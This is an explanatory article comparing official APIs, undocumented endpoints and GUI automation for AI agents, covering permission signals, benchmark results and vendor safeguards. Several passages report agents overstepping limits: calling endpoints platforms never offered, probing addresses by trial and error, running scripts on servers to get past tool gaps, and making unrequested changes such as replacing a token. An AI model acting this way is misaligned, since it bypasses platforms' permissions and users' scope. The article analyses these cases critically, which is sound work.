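# Whether AI agents should prefer official APIs to interfaces built for people

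## The routes an agent can take and what makes one of them sanctioned

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal a person has set. A personal agent acts for one individual across many companies' services, cancelling an order at one and reading a bank balance at another. Nearly everything useful such an agent does happens on systems that belong to someone else. The platform is the company or body whose website, app or data the agent is trying to use.

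Many platforms that have pages and buttons for people have also built an application programming interface (API), a set of defined requests that one program can use to get data or actions from another. An official API is one that the platform documents and offers to outside programs on stated conditions. Whether an agent should prefer the official API to the page, and what it should do when there is no official API, depends on engineering, security, contracts and commercial interests.

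A shopper who ordered shoes in the wrong size asks an agent to cancel the order. This task illustrates most of the routes an agent can take.

### Four ways to cancel an order

Shopify, whose software runs online shops for merchants, has an official API request for cancelling an order. Shopify's *Cancel an order* describes a single message that the calling program sends to the shop's address. The message contains the order's ID, a reason code, a choice of refund, a yes or no on returning the goods to stock and, in a header, an access token that identifies the program and its rights. Shopify returns a short structured reply with a job ID, the value "done": false and an empty list of errors. This means Shopify has accepted the request, but the agent has to check later whether the order has been cancelled. Shopify can see which program made the request, what rights it has and what it asked for.

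The conditions are explicit too. According to Shopify's *orderCancel*, the request works only if nobody has already cancelled the order, no payment authorization is pending, no return is in progress and any outstanding shipment can still be stopped. The token must also carry an OAuth scope called write_orders. OAuth is a standard for giving a program access to an account without handing over the password, and a scope limits what the program may do there. GoDaddy's *cancelOrder* lists a narrower scope, named for cancellation alone.

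A write_orders token acts on the merchant's behalf, so a shop's own customer-service agent might hold one, but a shopper's personal agent would not. For shoppers, Shopify has a separate API that "authenticates buyers, not apps", according to its *Customer Account API reference*. The shopper signs in at the shop, and the resulting token gives access to that shopper's own account data. Agents often reach APIs of this kind through a connector, a ready-made link between an agent and one service. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a service describe its functions to an AI model as tools the model can call. Shopify's *Customer Accounts MCP server* is one example. Before an assistant can use it to look up a signed-in customer's orders, the developer has to register an app, request access to customer data and give a reason for wanting each field, including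 the phone number.

When a person presses the cancel button, the shop's website usually sends a background request to an address on the shop's server. If the platform never offered that address to outsiders, it is an undocumented endpoint. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, a system that finds such endpoints by recording a browser's network traffic, works out what input each one requires, and shares the description with other agents. Each agent then calls the endpoint with its own user's credentials, which stay encrypted on the user's machine, and gets back the structured data that the page would have turned into text and buttons. The platform receives what looks much like a request from its own page, made by a signed-in customer, with no token to identify the caller as a different program.

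The attraction is speed. Once Unbrowse had learned the endpoints, it answered lookup questions on 94 websites in 950 milliseconds on average, against 3,404 for a scripted browser. Learning a new one took a median of 8.2 seconds. Tham works for the company behind Unbrowse, and none of the test tasks changed anything in anyone's account, so the results don't cover tasks that do. Endpoints also change without notice. Unbrowse re-tests its stored ones every six hours, but only those that are safe to call because they just read data. A stored recipe for cancelling orders could go stale without anyone knowing until an agent tried to use it.

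The agent can also open the order page and cancel as the shopper would. This is GUI automation, which means operating a graphical user interface made for people by reading the page or screen, then clicking and typing. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* (2024) describes how this works with screenshots. The model receives a screenshot, counts the pixels to the right button and sends back a click or some typing, and the next screenshot shows the result. Other agents read a text outline of the elements on the screen. One request becomes half a dozen steps: sign in, find the order, press cancel, choose a reason, confirm and read the notice.

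An agent using the web page works inside the shopper's own login, so it can do whatever the shopper can do, including things nobody asked for. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), a comparison from Microsoft, counts this broad access as a security weakness of GUI automation. The platform sees page loads and clicks under the customer's name. Its simplest clue that a program is making them is the user-agent string, the line in a web request that identifies the browser or program, but this clue is reliable only if the agent fills it in honestly. GUI automation is different from scraping, which means extracting data by program from pages written for human readers. Through scraping, the shopper could learn whether the shoes have shipped but could not cancel the order.

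An agent uses a shop's order page in the same way whether the shop allows agents or forbids them, with the same screenshots, clicks and login. eBay forbids them unless they have its permission. PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* reported that, since 20 February 2026, eBay's user agreement has named "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" among the automated means that need permission. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* set the old and new clauses side by side, and the old one already ruled out automated access "for any purpose". The update therefore added examples to an existing ban, which applies even to an agent used only to cancel something.

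The response to a request for a barred page is harder to predict. The page may load as usual, or the platform may recognise the agent by its IP address, user-agent string or browser fingerprint and return an error, a CAPTCHA or fake content. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes all of these methods of detecting and responding to unwanted crawlers.

### Two axes

The routes differ in whether the interface was made for machines or for people, and in whether the platform permits agents to use it. People easily confuse these two differences.

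| | Platform permits agents | Platform does not permit agents |
|---|---|---|
| Interface made for machines | Official API | Undocumented endpoint |
| Interface made for people | Web page open to agents | Web page barred to agents |

A sanctioned route is any route in the middle column, whether it uses an API or a page. An undocumented endpoint is in the right column because nobody offered it, but that is weaker than a ban, and Tham and colleagues say that sites which have not opted in to their scheme occupy a "grey area". The official API is a sanctioned route only for a program that meets the platform's conditions, so a program that borrows another developer's token is using the API without permission.

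In this table, "prefer APIs" is a rule for choosing between rows, and "prefer permitted routes" is a rule for choosing between columns. The rules agree when the choice is between an official API and a barred page, which is common enough that they look like one rule. They disagree when the choice is between an undocumented endpoint and an open page. Unbrowse strictly follows the first rule. It tries an endpoint it has stored, then one from the shared index, and launches a browser only if both fail. None of this requires the site owner's agreement. An agent that put permission first would use the open page instead of the endpoint.

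### How a platform signals permission

Terms of service are the fullest statement of what a platform allows, but software doesn't enforce them, so the agent or the company that built it has to read them and decide whether they apply. Amazon v. Perplexity is partly about whether ignoring them can also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against unauthorised access to computers.

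A more compact signal is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, and *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, set it out as a proposed internet standard in 2022. The file groups its rules by the names of crawlers, which are programs that visit websites automatically, and each rule allows or disallows a path. A program follows the group that matches its name, which should also appear in its user-agent string. If no group matches, it follows the one marked with an asterisk, and if that is missing too, no rules apply. When two rules conflict, the one that matches more of the address applies. A shop could therefore close its checkout pages to every program and open its order pages to one agent by name.

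A robots.txt file can specify bot names and paths, but it has no syntax for conditions on behaviour. When Shopify wanted to rule out purchases without a final human review, in July 2025, it had to write the rule in English. Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases* quoted the message, which begins "checkouts are for humans" and directs legitimate developers to Shopify's official checkout kit. It is unclear how much difference the message made. Ilya Grigorik of Shopify said that it "doesn't add or remove any rules for bots or agents", according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Lays Out New Rules Governing AI Agents*. TechSpot noted that eBay also put a similar notice in its robots.txt before it rewrote its user agreement.

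The file also cannot keep anyone out. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization", and that a site that needs to control access should use real authentication. Many crawlers do comply. Liu and colleagues set up test sites and listed 24 AI user agents. They could observe eight of them, and all but ByteDance's Bytespider obeyed the file.

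It is less clear that robots.txt applies to personal agents at all. The standard is meant for programs such as search engines' crawlers, which follow links from page to page. An agent that uses an ordinary browser to open one page for one person may send the browser's usual user-agent string, and its maker may not consider it a crawler. Companies had already differed on a similar case, programs that fetch a page because a user has just asked an assistant about it. OpenAI's fetcher obeyed robots.txt in the tests by Liu and colleagues, while Meta did not claim in its documentation that its fetcher would.

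A login wall checks the account, so an agent with the shopper's password or open session can get through. OAuth scopes come closest to a permission that a server can check for itself, and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a specification for shopping through agents, applies them to this errand. Under UCP's *Identity Linking Capability*, the agent's company asks for a scope called order:manage, which the specification's sample text describes as "cancel, return, or modify post-purchase". The shopper signs in on the shop's own site and consents, and the shop issues a token, which records that the shopper and the shop have agreed to the same thing. If a later request needs a scope that the token lacks, the shop refuses it and names the scopes required. If the shopper unlinks the account, the agent's company has to revoke the token.

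Without an arrangement like that, the two permissions can conflict. An eBay customer who tells an agent to cancel an order has consented, but the customer also promised eBay not to use automated means and can't consent on eBay's behalf. People tend to overlook the reverse case, where the platform has given permission but the customer hasn't. A merchant's program with write_orders has Shopify's permission to cancel an order even if the buyer still wants the shoes.

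### The strict rule and the conditional rule

There are two simple rules for getting agents to favour official APIs. The strict rule is to use the official API or stop. The conditional rule is to use the official API where one exists and the page otherwise.

Shopify's *Order MCP* documents an interface where the strict and conditional rules lead to different actions. It serves agents that have bought something for a shopper, and its one tool, get_order, returns the current state of an order the agent placed. Each call names the agent's profile so the platform can identify it. There is no tool for cancelling an order. For starting a refund or return, the documentation points to the order's status page, a web page for people. If an agent had bought the wrong shoes, under the strict rule it would only give the shopper the link, while under the conditional rule it would open the page and start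 the refund or return itself.

The conditional rule needs two changes before an agent could follow it. "Where one exists" has to mean that an API exists for this action, this user and this agent, because Shopify has an API request for cancelling orders but the shopper's agent has no token for it. The rule also has to require that the platform permits agents on the page, because "otherwise the page" would send an agent on eBay to a page from which eBay bars it. The strict rule avoids this problem, but an agent following it would turn down most errands on the web, including many on pages whose owners have no objection. Most websites have no public API, as Tham and colleagues point out, and those that do often require registration and approval.

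Which rule is better depends on reliability, oversight, reversibility, compliance and incentives. Reliability is how often the agent finishes the task correctly. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues judged APIs more reliable because page redesigns break GUI automation and errors accumulate over many steps. That advantage is shrinking, and *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) found the two within four points.

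Neither APIs nor pages are always better for oversight, meaning the ability to watch and limit the agent. A platform can restrict an API call to a set scope, but the shopper can see the agent's clicks on a page and cannot see the call. Both routes can expose the agent to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. This text can appear on a page or in customer reviews and messages returned by an API.

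Some actions are irreversible whichever route the agent takes. Shopify warns that a cancelled order can't be restored, and clicking a button instead of calling the API wouldn't change that. But a web page may show a confirmation prompt before the final step, while an API call goes ahead unless the agent's developer has built in a pause.

Compliance means following the platform's terms, and the law where it backs them. Incentives concern how platforms respond to agents' habits. A platform has less reason to build an API for agents that will click through any page regardless, but if agents refuse every page, a platform can keep them out by not building an API.

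## The same web tasks done by browsing, by API and by both

People who argue for giving agents APIs often cite an experiment from October 2024. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues gave three agents tasks that researchers normally use to test web browsing. The agent that could only browse completed 14.8% of the tasks, the one that could only call APIs completed 29.2%, and the one that could do both completed 38.9%.

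All three ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so those percentages are out of date. In later, similar comparisons with stronger models, most of the API's lead in success rate has disappeared, and the API has gone from the more expensive option to the cheaper one.

### Five websites and three agents

The tasks came from WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks on private copies of common kinds of website. The sites are an online shop, the admin site staff use to run the shop, a map, a clone of the discussion site Reddit, and a GitLab site where programmers store and manage code. One task is to change the delivery address of the latest order, and another is to find every international airport within a 50 km drive of a university. Depending on the task, WebArena checks the agent's answer, the change in the site's data or the page where the agent finishes.

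The browsing agent read each page as a text outline, called an accessibility tree, and acted by clicking and typing. The API agent wrote short Python programs that sent requests to the site and read the structured replies. The hybrid agent could use either method at every step.

An agent also needs to find out what an API can do, and the documentation for a large API is too long to put in every prompt. For sites with fewer than 100 endpoints, Song and colleagues included all of it in the prompt. For larger APIs, the prompt listed every endpoint with a one-line description, and the agent could call a lookup tool to get the full entry for any endpoint that seemed useful. If a call failed, the agent could look up a different endpoint.

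| Site | Endpoints | Browsing | API | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 988 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop back office | the same 556 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Reddit clone | 31 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Tasks across two sites | varies | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| All tasks | | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

The number of endpoints was a poor guide to how well the API agent did. The map's 53 endpoints covered most of what the tasks required, and the agent did as well there as on GitLab, which had 988. The shop's 556 left out some actions, such as adding an item to a wish list, and in the back office the API agent did slightly worse than the browsing agent. The Reddit clone gives the most direct evidence that coverage matters. With the original 18 endpoints, the API agent completed 9.4% of the tasks. Song and colleagues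 wrote 13 more, including one for voting on posts, and the score doubled to 18.9%.

In a manual review of 100 sampled tasks, half were impossible with the API alone. Of the other 50, the API agent got 33 right. An agent following the strict rule would therefore have had to give up on half the sample, even though nobody objected to browsing on those sites.

The hybrid agent did best because it could fill such gaps. One back-office task was to delete all the negative reviews of a product called "Sybil running short". The API had no endpoint for reading or deleting reviews, and doing the whole task by clicking took more steps than the browsing agent was allowed. The hybrid agent used the API to get the address of the product's page, then opened the page and worked through the reviews there.

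### Counting one user's commits

Another task asked how many commits, meaning saved changes to code, a user called SaptakS had made to a project called a11yproject. The browsing agent logged in, opened the project and found its list of commits. Other people's commits filled the top of the list, so the agent scrolled down, found none by SaptakS and scrolled again. It reached its limit of 15 steps and answered that SaptakS had made none.

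The API agent needed three lines of Python. The first requested the project's commits, the second turned the reply into a list, and the third counted the entries with SaptakS as the author.

The browsing agent's answer was worse than an error message, because someone who reads "zero" has no reason to doubt it. An API call can go wrong in the same way. APIs often return long lists one page at a time, and the prompt for the API agent warned that a response might contain only the first few entries. The three lines, as Song and colleagues print them, make a single request, so they could also undercount on a project with a long history.

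An agent has more chances to make a mistake when a task takes more steps. Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, that the steps are independent and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing *n* steps is then 0.98 to the power *n*, which is 74% for 15 steps by browsing and 94% for 3 steps by API. If the agent improves to 99.5% per step, the chances become 93% and 98.5%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to less than 6 without any change to either interface. If this arithmetic is roughly right, better models should remove much of the API's advantage.

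It explains less of the 2024 result than the commit example suggests. The browsing agent averaged 8.4 steps per task, only slightly more than the API agent's 7.8. Tasks that the API could solve needed only 2.1 calls on average, but the API agent spent most of its steps looking up documentation, fixing its errors and checking its output. Its advantage probably came from how much one successful call could do. Real agents also recover from mistakes, which the arithmetic leaves out.

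The API agent cost about $1.20 per task, compared with $0.10 for browsing and $1.40 for the hybrid. Most of the API agent's extra cost over browsing came from the endpoint descriptions in its prompt. Its cost ranged from $0.60 per task on the Reddit clone to $1.70 on GitLab. Including failed attempts, each completed task cost very roughly $0.70 by browsing and $4 by API.

### Whose APIs they were

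Song and colleagues used both official and unofficial APIs, so these results don't specifically support official ones. For GitLab, the map and the shop, they used published documentation. Where documentation was missing, they searched a website's own code for undocumented calls and had GPT-4o write instructions for using them. For the Reddit clone, they wrote endpoints themselves, imitating those of the real Reddit.

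Every site was also a private copy, so no platform could block the agents, and the researchers could supply whatever access the tasks required, including an administrator's token for the shop's back office. The experiment therefore compares an interface made for machines with one made for people, without considering permission. It made no distinction between undocumented and official endpoints.

On the public web, an agent often couldn't repeat the API agent's work. Song and colleagues note, for example, that Amazon has no API for shopping. Their results give a platform good reason to build a thorough API. They are a much weaker reason for an agent to avoid a page that the platform lets it use, and they don't support using an endpoint that the platform never offered.

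### The gap with stronger models

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft compared the designs of API and GUI agents but did not test them against each other on a set of tasks. The Decoder's *Microsoft finds API agents are faster but GUI agents more flexible* illustrated the comparison with a calendar event, which an API agent can schedule with a single function call. The researchers also thought the two approaches could work well together. Their explanation of why APIs should be faster still holds, but benchmarks have since weakened the claim about reliability.

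In *MCPWorld*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 201 tasks in ten desktop programs, including a code editor and a flashcard app. They modified or monitored the programs internally so they could check whether each task had succeeded without relying on the screen. The agent completed 70.65% of the tasks through the screen, 53.23% through MCP tools alone and 75.12% with both. The comparison slightly favors the screen, because the screen agent could also run typed commands.

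Missing tools caused nearly half of the failures in the tools-only condition. But on tasks that took a person more than ten steps, agents succeeded more often with tools alone (40.00%) than with the screen alone (35.56%), and most often with both (51.11%). On tasks of up to five steps, adding tools to the screen made no difference. This is roughly what one would expect if errors accumulate over long sequences of clicks.

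The benefit of tools also depends on the model. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, tested agents on 361 desktop tasks, with the screen alone and with 158 MCP tools added. With a limit of 50 steps, the score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 12.8% to 25.2%, while that of Claude 4 Sonnet, which did far better with the screen alone, rose only from 40.1% to 43.3%. Some of the tools started as o3's solutions to tasks in the benchmark. Reviewers removed tools that fitted just one task, but the set may still have suited these tasks unusually well.

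The most useful comparison for web services is *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, April 2026), which tested three agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms: GitLab, the accounting and stock system ERPNext, and ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT support. Most of the researchers work for ServiceNow. The first agent used a browser, the second wrote its own API requests from a command line, and the third used ready-made MCP tools from open-source projects. The table gives the success rate, the cost of running the model and the time per task.

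| Model | Browser | Direct API | Ready-made MCP tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29, 123 s | 72.7%, $0.56, 53 s | 32.9%, $0.51, 26 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97, 114 s | 78.7%, $1.22, 77 s | 39.2%, $0.58, 28 s |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.4%, $0.43, 117 s | 73.5%, $0.19, 96 s | 38.8%, $0.23, 57 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69, 106 s | 77.5%, $0.09, 54 s | 37.1%, $0.11, 29 s |

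Three of the four models scored about the same in the browser as through the direct API, with a difference of about a point, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still did clearly better with the API. The gap was much wider for two smaller models with downloadable weights. Gemma-4-31B completed 25.0% of the tasks in the browser and 46.1% through the API, and Qwen-3.6-27B completed 34.8% and 54.5%. Because the tasks and scoring were identical, these results are better evidence that stronger models narrow the gap than any comparison with the 2024 percentages. Bechard and colleagues rewrote the GitLab tasks and built new checks, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

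Song and colleagues found the API agent more than 30 points ahead on GitLab, but in 2026 all four of the main models did better there in the browser, scoring 81% to 85% against 71% to 80% through the API. Counting commits was among the tasks where the browser had overtaken the API. GitLab displays the totals on a page, so a capable browsing agent can find that page and read off the number, while the API agent has to work it out from the project's history.

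*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* reports a newer result, a difference of four points or less between screen and API, but its tasks were unusual. Agents had to find their way through 3D scenes, ask a guide for directions and pick out objects in scans and videos. The researchers built the screen interface and the text API over the same operations, which makes this a clean test of the interface. Agents scored higher with the API in two of the four comparisons, by 4.0 and 1.2 points, and with the screen in the other two, by 1.3 and 1.4. The tasks didn't include the logins and pop-ups an agent meets in a real online shop.

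### What an API leaves out

In tests by Bechard and colleagues, the direct API agent completed about twice as many tasks as the agent with ready-made MCP tools, although both accessed the same platforms programmatically. The difference came from the tools' limited coverage. The ServiceNow tools couldn't order from the service catalogue or do several other jobs, which ruled out 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. Even on tasks that all the agents could in principle do, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 51.6% with the tools and 72.7% with the direct API. A tool for reporting an incident might accept a few fields when the API behind it accepts dozens.

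To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the collection of tools with a single tool that could send any request to the platform's API. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then completed 73.5% of the tasks at $0.15 each, which was cheaper than every other route they tried with that model. This matters for an agent told to prefer APIs, because its connector may offer far less than the official API does. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent with narrow tools got around this limit by writing a script and running it on the platform's server to get data that no tool provided.

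*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared screen agents with command-line agents on 440 tasks across 18 desktop applications. Both kinds of agent started from the same state and faced the same checks. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. The command-line agent reached 69.3% after the researchers added skills it had lacked. They used the benchmark's checks to guide those additions, so 69.3% probably overestimates how well the agent would do on new tasks.

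Bechard and colleagues sorted their tasks into 18 categories and found a clear difference in success between the browser and the direct API in only seven. The API did better when the agent had to assemble something with many parts. On ServiceNow forms, for instance, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 67% for the browser. The browser did better when the platform had a button for the task. For example, a ServiceNow administrator can temporarily act as another user with two clicks. Browser agents managed this in 95% of attempts and API agents in none. The API agents found what looked like the right endpoint and got a success response, but nothing changed because the feature depends on cookies stored in the browser.

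An agent with a high average success rate can also be unreliable across versions of the same task. The ServiceNow tasks came in 33 types with ten versions of each, such as the same form with different details. Using the API, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on about 79% of individual tasks but got all ten versions right in only 41% of the types. In the browser, it got all ten right in 48% of the types. GPT-5.4 did so in 46% with the API and 15% in the browser. With either method, a user who delegates a recurring task would still have to check the results.

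These success rates also measure only whether the requested change was there at the end, so an agent could make an extra change and still pass. Bechard and colleagues went through the API agent's requests and found that it had made or attempted unrequested changes in 9 of 465 tasks that asked only for information. One task was to read a private token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one. The researchers couldn't make the same count for the browser because in their logs a click that submits a form looks like a click that opens a menu.

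### Why the costs changed places

In 2024 the API agent cost about twelve times as much per task as the browsing agent, but in 2026 the browser cost about two to eight times as much as the direct API, depending on the model.

Bechard and colleagues gave their API agent no documentation in the main comparison, so it relied on what the model had learned in training and on trial and error. When they supplied documentation, the success rate barely changed, falling from 72.7% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rising from 78.7% to 79.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. All three platforms have public documentation that the models may have seen in training. Documentation did help Claude Sonnet on ERPNext, the least common of the three, so an agent using a small company's API might still need it.

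Browsing uses many tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for, because every page gives the model a long outline or a screenshot to process. Filling in a ServiceNow form used an average of 513,000 tokens in the browser and 42,000 through the API. Browsing used more tokens in every category but one, including those where it was more accurate.

The saving in time is smaller. Across all the tasks, the direct API averaged between 53 and 96 seconds and the browser between 106 and 123. An agent spends much of its time deciding what to do next, and a faster interface doesn't shorten that.

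### Agents that can choose

An agent that can use both the browser and the API should complete more tasks than an agent limited to one. On ServiceNow, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the API agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent couldn't, and the browser agent solved 51 that the API agent couldn't. An agent that always picked the right route for each task would have completed 89.1%, against about 73% for either route alone.

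The real hybrid agent fell far short of that. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 72.1% of the ServiceNow tasks, no better than either route alone, and cost almost four times as much as the direct API. Its prompt included advice to use the command line for work with data, but 82% of its actions were in the browser. It would take 30 to 50 browser actions to filter a list through menus when it could have used a few API calls. Claude Opus 4.6 chose between the two routes better and completed 83.0% of the tasks, the best ServiceNow result of any setup, but it cost more than using the API alone.

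Song and colleagues had seen the same problem on a smaller scale. Their API agent needed only one call to find the email address of the person with the most commits to a project. The hybrid agent could have made the same call, but it tried to count the commits in the browser and ran out of steps.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) found that agents leave tools unused. Even a reasoning model with both a screen and MCP tools used a tool on fewer than one task in five. A lack of suitable tools wasn't the main reason, since only about a quarter of the tasks had none. In the video player VLC, tools could have helped with nearly every task, but neither model tested ever called one.

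Giving an agent more tools can lower its success rate and increase the number of tokens it uses. Jia and colleagues normally showed the agent only the tools for the program it was using. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 at once, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) compared three systems on WebArena and found that adding tools generally increased token use, most of all in a system with a very large API library, where the agent needed extra steps to search the library and choose from it.

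Bechard and colleagues recommend starting with the API and switching to the browser for the kinds of task where using the page is more direct. Some AI laboratories already build a similar order into their products. The results support this as a way to save money without losing accuracy. But the tests used platforms with extensive APIs and gave the agent working credentials for all of them, and a shopper's agent usually has neither. The hybrid agent's behavior also suggests that a sentence in the prompt won't be enough to make an agent follow the order.

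### Faster through endpoints nobody offered

When a platform has no official API, an agent can still get some of an API's speed by calling the endpoints behind the platform's own pages. In the lookups that Tham and colleagues timed, these endpoints were on average 3.6 times as fast as a scripted browser, with a median speedup of 5.4 times. The best-prepared lookups took less than 100 milliseconds. If an agent first has to search the shared index for an endpoint, the search adds 50 to 200 milliseconds and a fee of up to half a cent.

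Tham and colleagues cite the WebArena experiment as "empirical validation" of their idea that direct access beats browsing. It supports the part of this idea about interfaces, since Song and colleagues also used undocumented calls. But Song and colleagues called endpoints on copies of websites that they ran themselves, whereas Unbrowse calls endpoints on other people's live websites. Tham and colleagues describe those endpoints as "never intended for public consumption".

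The direct API agent in the 2026 tests shows how easily an agent could drift from one kind of endpoint to the other. While ordering an iPad through ServiceNow, it got "not found" errors from some addresses and tried others until the order went through. An agent working by trial and error learns which addresses respond, but it can't tell from a successful reply whether the platform has offered that address to outsiders.

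Tham and colleagues also give a formula for when an agent should pay to use their index instead of finding its own way through a site in a browser. It should do so when

fee < delay + computing + tokens + (chance of failure × cost of retrying).

Everything on the right is a cost of using the browser, while the only cost of calling the endpoint included on the left is the fee. The calculation leaves out what the shopper would lose if a platform noticed the calls and suspended their account.

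## Claude's order of tools and what laboratories tell their agents

Anthropic already publishes an order of tools for Claude Cowork, a product in which its model, Claude, carries out office tasks for a user. The order is much like the one that Bechard and colleagues recommend. According to the help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude tries a connector first. If the service has no connector, Claude may use a browser, and after that it can control the screen directly, clicking and typing in the apps on the user's computer.

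Anthropic calls this using "the most precise tool first" and describes connectors as the fastest and most reliable path. In Anthropic's example, pulling messages from the workplace chat service Slack through the connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. The claim about speed is plausible, but reliability depends on the connector. In tests by Bechard and colleagues, ready-made tools with missing functions did much worse than a browser.

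Both reasons concern the interface, not whether Slack or any other company wants an agent in its app. The order often leads Claude to an approved route anyway, because most connectors run on official APIs, but when Claude uses the browser or the screen, there is no assurance that the company approves.

### What the user approves at each level

Users usually give a connector its main approval when they link an account and agree to a set of OAuth scopes. After that, Claude can do what the scopes allow.

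At the browser level, Cowork has two options. One is a browser built into the desktop app. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* promotes it for jobs such as working through "a portal that has no connector". The browser starts without any of the user's logins. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains that the user can sign in to sites there or import cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in. The import tool lists sites one by one, with banking, email and sign-in providers labelled at the top, but every box starts ticked. A user who clicks straight through gives Claude the cookies for every site listed, and the logins remain available in later sessions on that computer.

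The other option is a browser extension that works in the user's own Chrome, "using your existing logins", according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. The safeguards are the same in both browsers. Claude asks before it acts on a site for the first time, Anthropic blocks sites it considers high-risk, and a safety check compares each action with what the user requested. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* adds that users can have Claude ask before it acts or let it work through a task with only the automatic check. Administrators of company accounts can list the sites that Claude may or may not visit.

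At the screen level, the user approves each app before Claude can interact with it. Anthropic blocks some sensitive apps by default, giving investment and trading platforms and cryptocurrency as examples, and the user can add more apps to a blocklist. Anthropic also recommends keeping Claude out of banking, healthcare and government apps, though banking isn't among its examples of blocked apps.

The help page warns that Claude works without a sandbox, a closed environment that would keep its mistakes away from the user's real files and apps. Claude's screenshots can capture anything visible on the screen or in the approved apps, including other people's private information. Approving one app can also affect another. For example, if Claude clicks a link in an approved email app, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the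 Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Anthropic has trained Claude to avoid transferring money and deleting files, but warns that it may occasionally do so anyway.

Developers who build their own products with computer use get stricter instructions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* says computer use requires a sandbox, and the company's sample version runs inside a container, a sealed-off software environment. Cowork runs without that protection because it is meant to work with the user's own apps and files.

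Claude's access tends to widen as it moves down the order. A connector's token carries named scopes, a signed-in browser can do whatever the account can do on that site, and screen control reaches across every approved app. Limiting access seems a better reason for the order than speed, though Anthropic doesn't give it. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) comes closer when it warns developers that anything on a screen could contain a prompt injection and calls this "fundamentally different from a typical API integration where you control the inputs". The difference is smaller for a connector that reads email, because strangers write those inputs too.

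### When a tool is missing or breaks

Anthropic says that if the browser a user has set as preferred isn't available, Claude tells the user and continues with the other browser. If the user asked for a particular browser by name, Claude asks before switching.

However, the two browsers may have very different logins. A user might prefer the built-in browser because it isn't signed in to anything. If it becomes unavailable and Claude continues in Chrome, Claude could gain access to the user's email and shopping accounts after telling the user about the switch but without asking permission. Claude would still need approval for each new site, but not for sites the user had already approved.

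The help page has no similar rule for a connector that exists but fails. Anthropic's developer documentation gives more detail on failed screen actions. Claude can send several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. If one fails, the developer's program must skip the rest and report which actions succeeded, which failed and which it never ran. Claude then makes a new plan. The program returns the failed action with an error flag and a written description. A frozen window and a refusal could carry the same flag, so Claude would have to tell them apart from the description.

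OpenAI leaves more of the choice to the model. The *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that the assistant typically decides which of its tools suits a task. Developers decide which tools to offer, and a user or developer can limit the choice further by agreeing on a scope. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in writing, with fields for allowed tools, a time limit and a maximum cost. If the agent can't finish within that scope, it should tell the user and ask for approval. This applies whether a connector is missing or broken, provided that the scope specifies the tools. If the scope says only "cancel my order", switching to the browser might not count as leaving it.

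MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work uses a browser in the cloud, while Codex, OpenAI's programming product, has one inside the app. An instruction to "use the browser" could therefore mean a different machine and different logins in each product.

In its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model released in October 2025 for operating screens, Google also left much of the choice to developers. They could remove built-in actions and add their own functions, including ones that call an API. When the model marked an action as needing the user's confirmation, Google required developers to get it.

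Microsoft organises its controls around actions. Its *Application card* for Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork describes a connector as a link that lets the agent retrieve information or act outside Microsoft 365. Before a sensitive action, such as sending an email, the agent pauses and shows a dialog asking the user to approve or cancel it. For another agent, Scout, Microsoft lets users require approval for particular files and folders, and recommends modes without step-by-step approval only for low-risk work. Tying approval to the action has an advantage over tying it to the interface the agent uses, because the approval should still apply if the agent switches from a connector to a web page.

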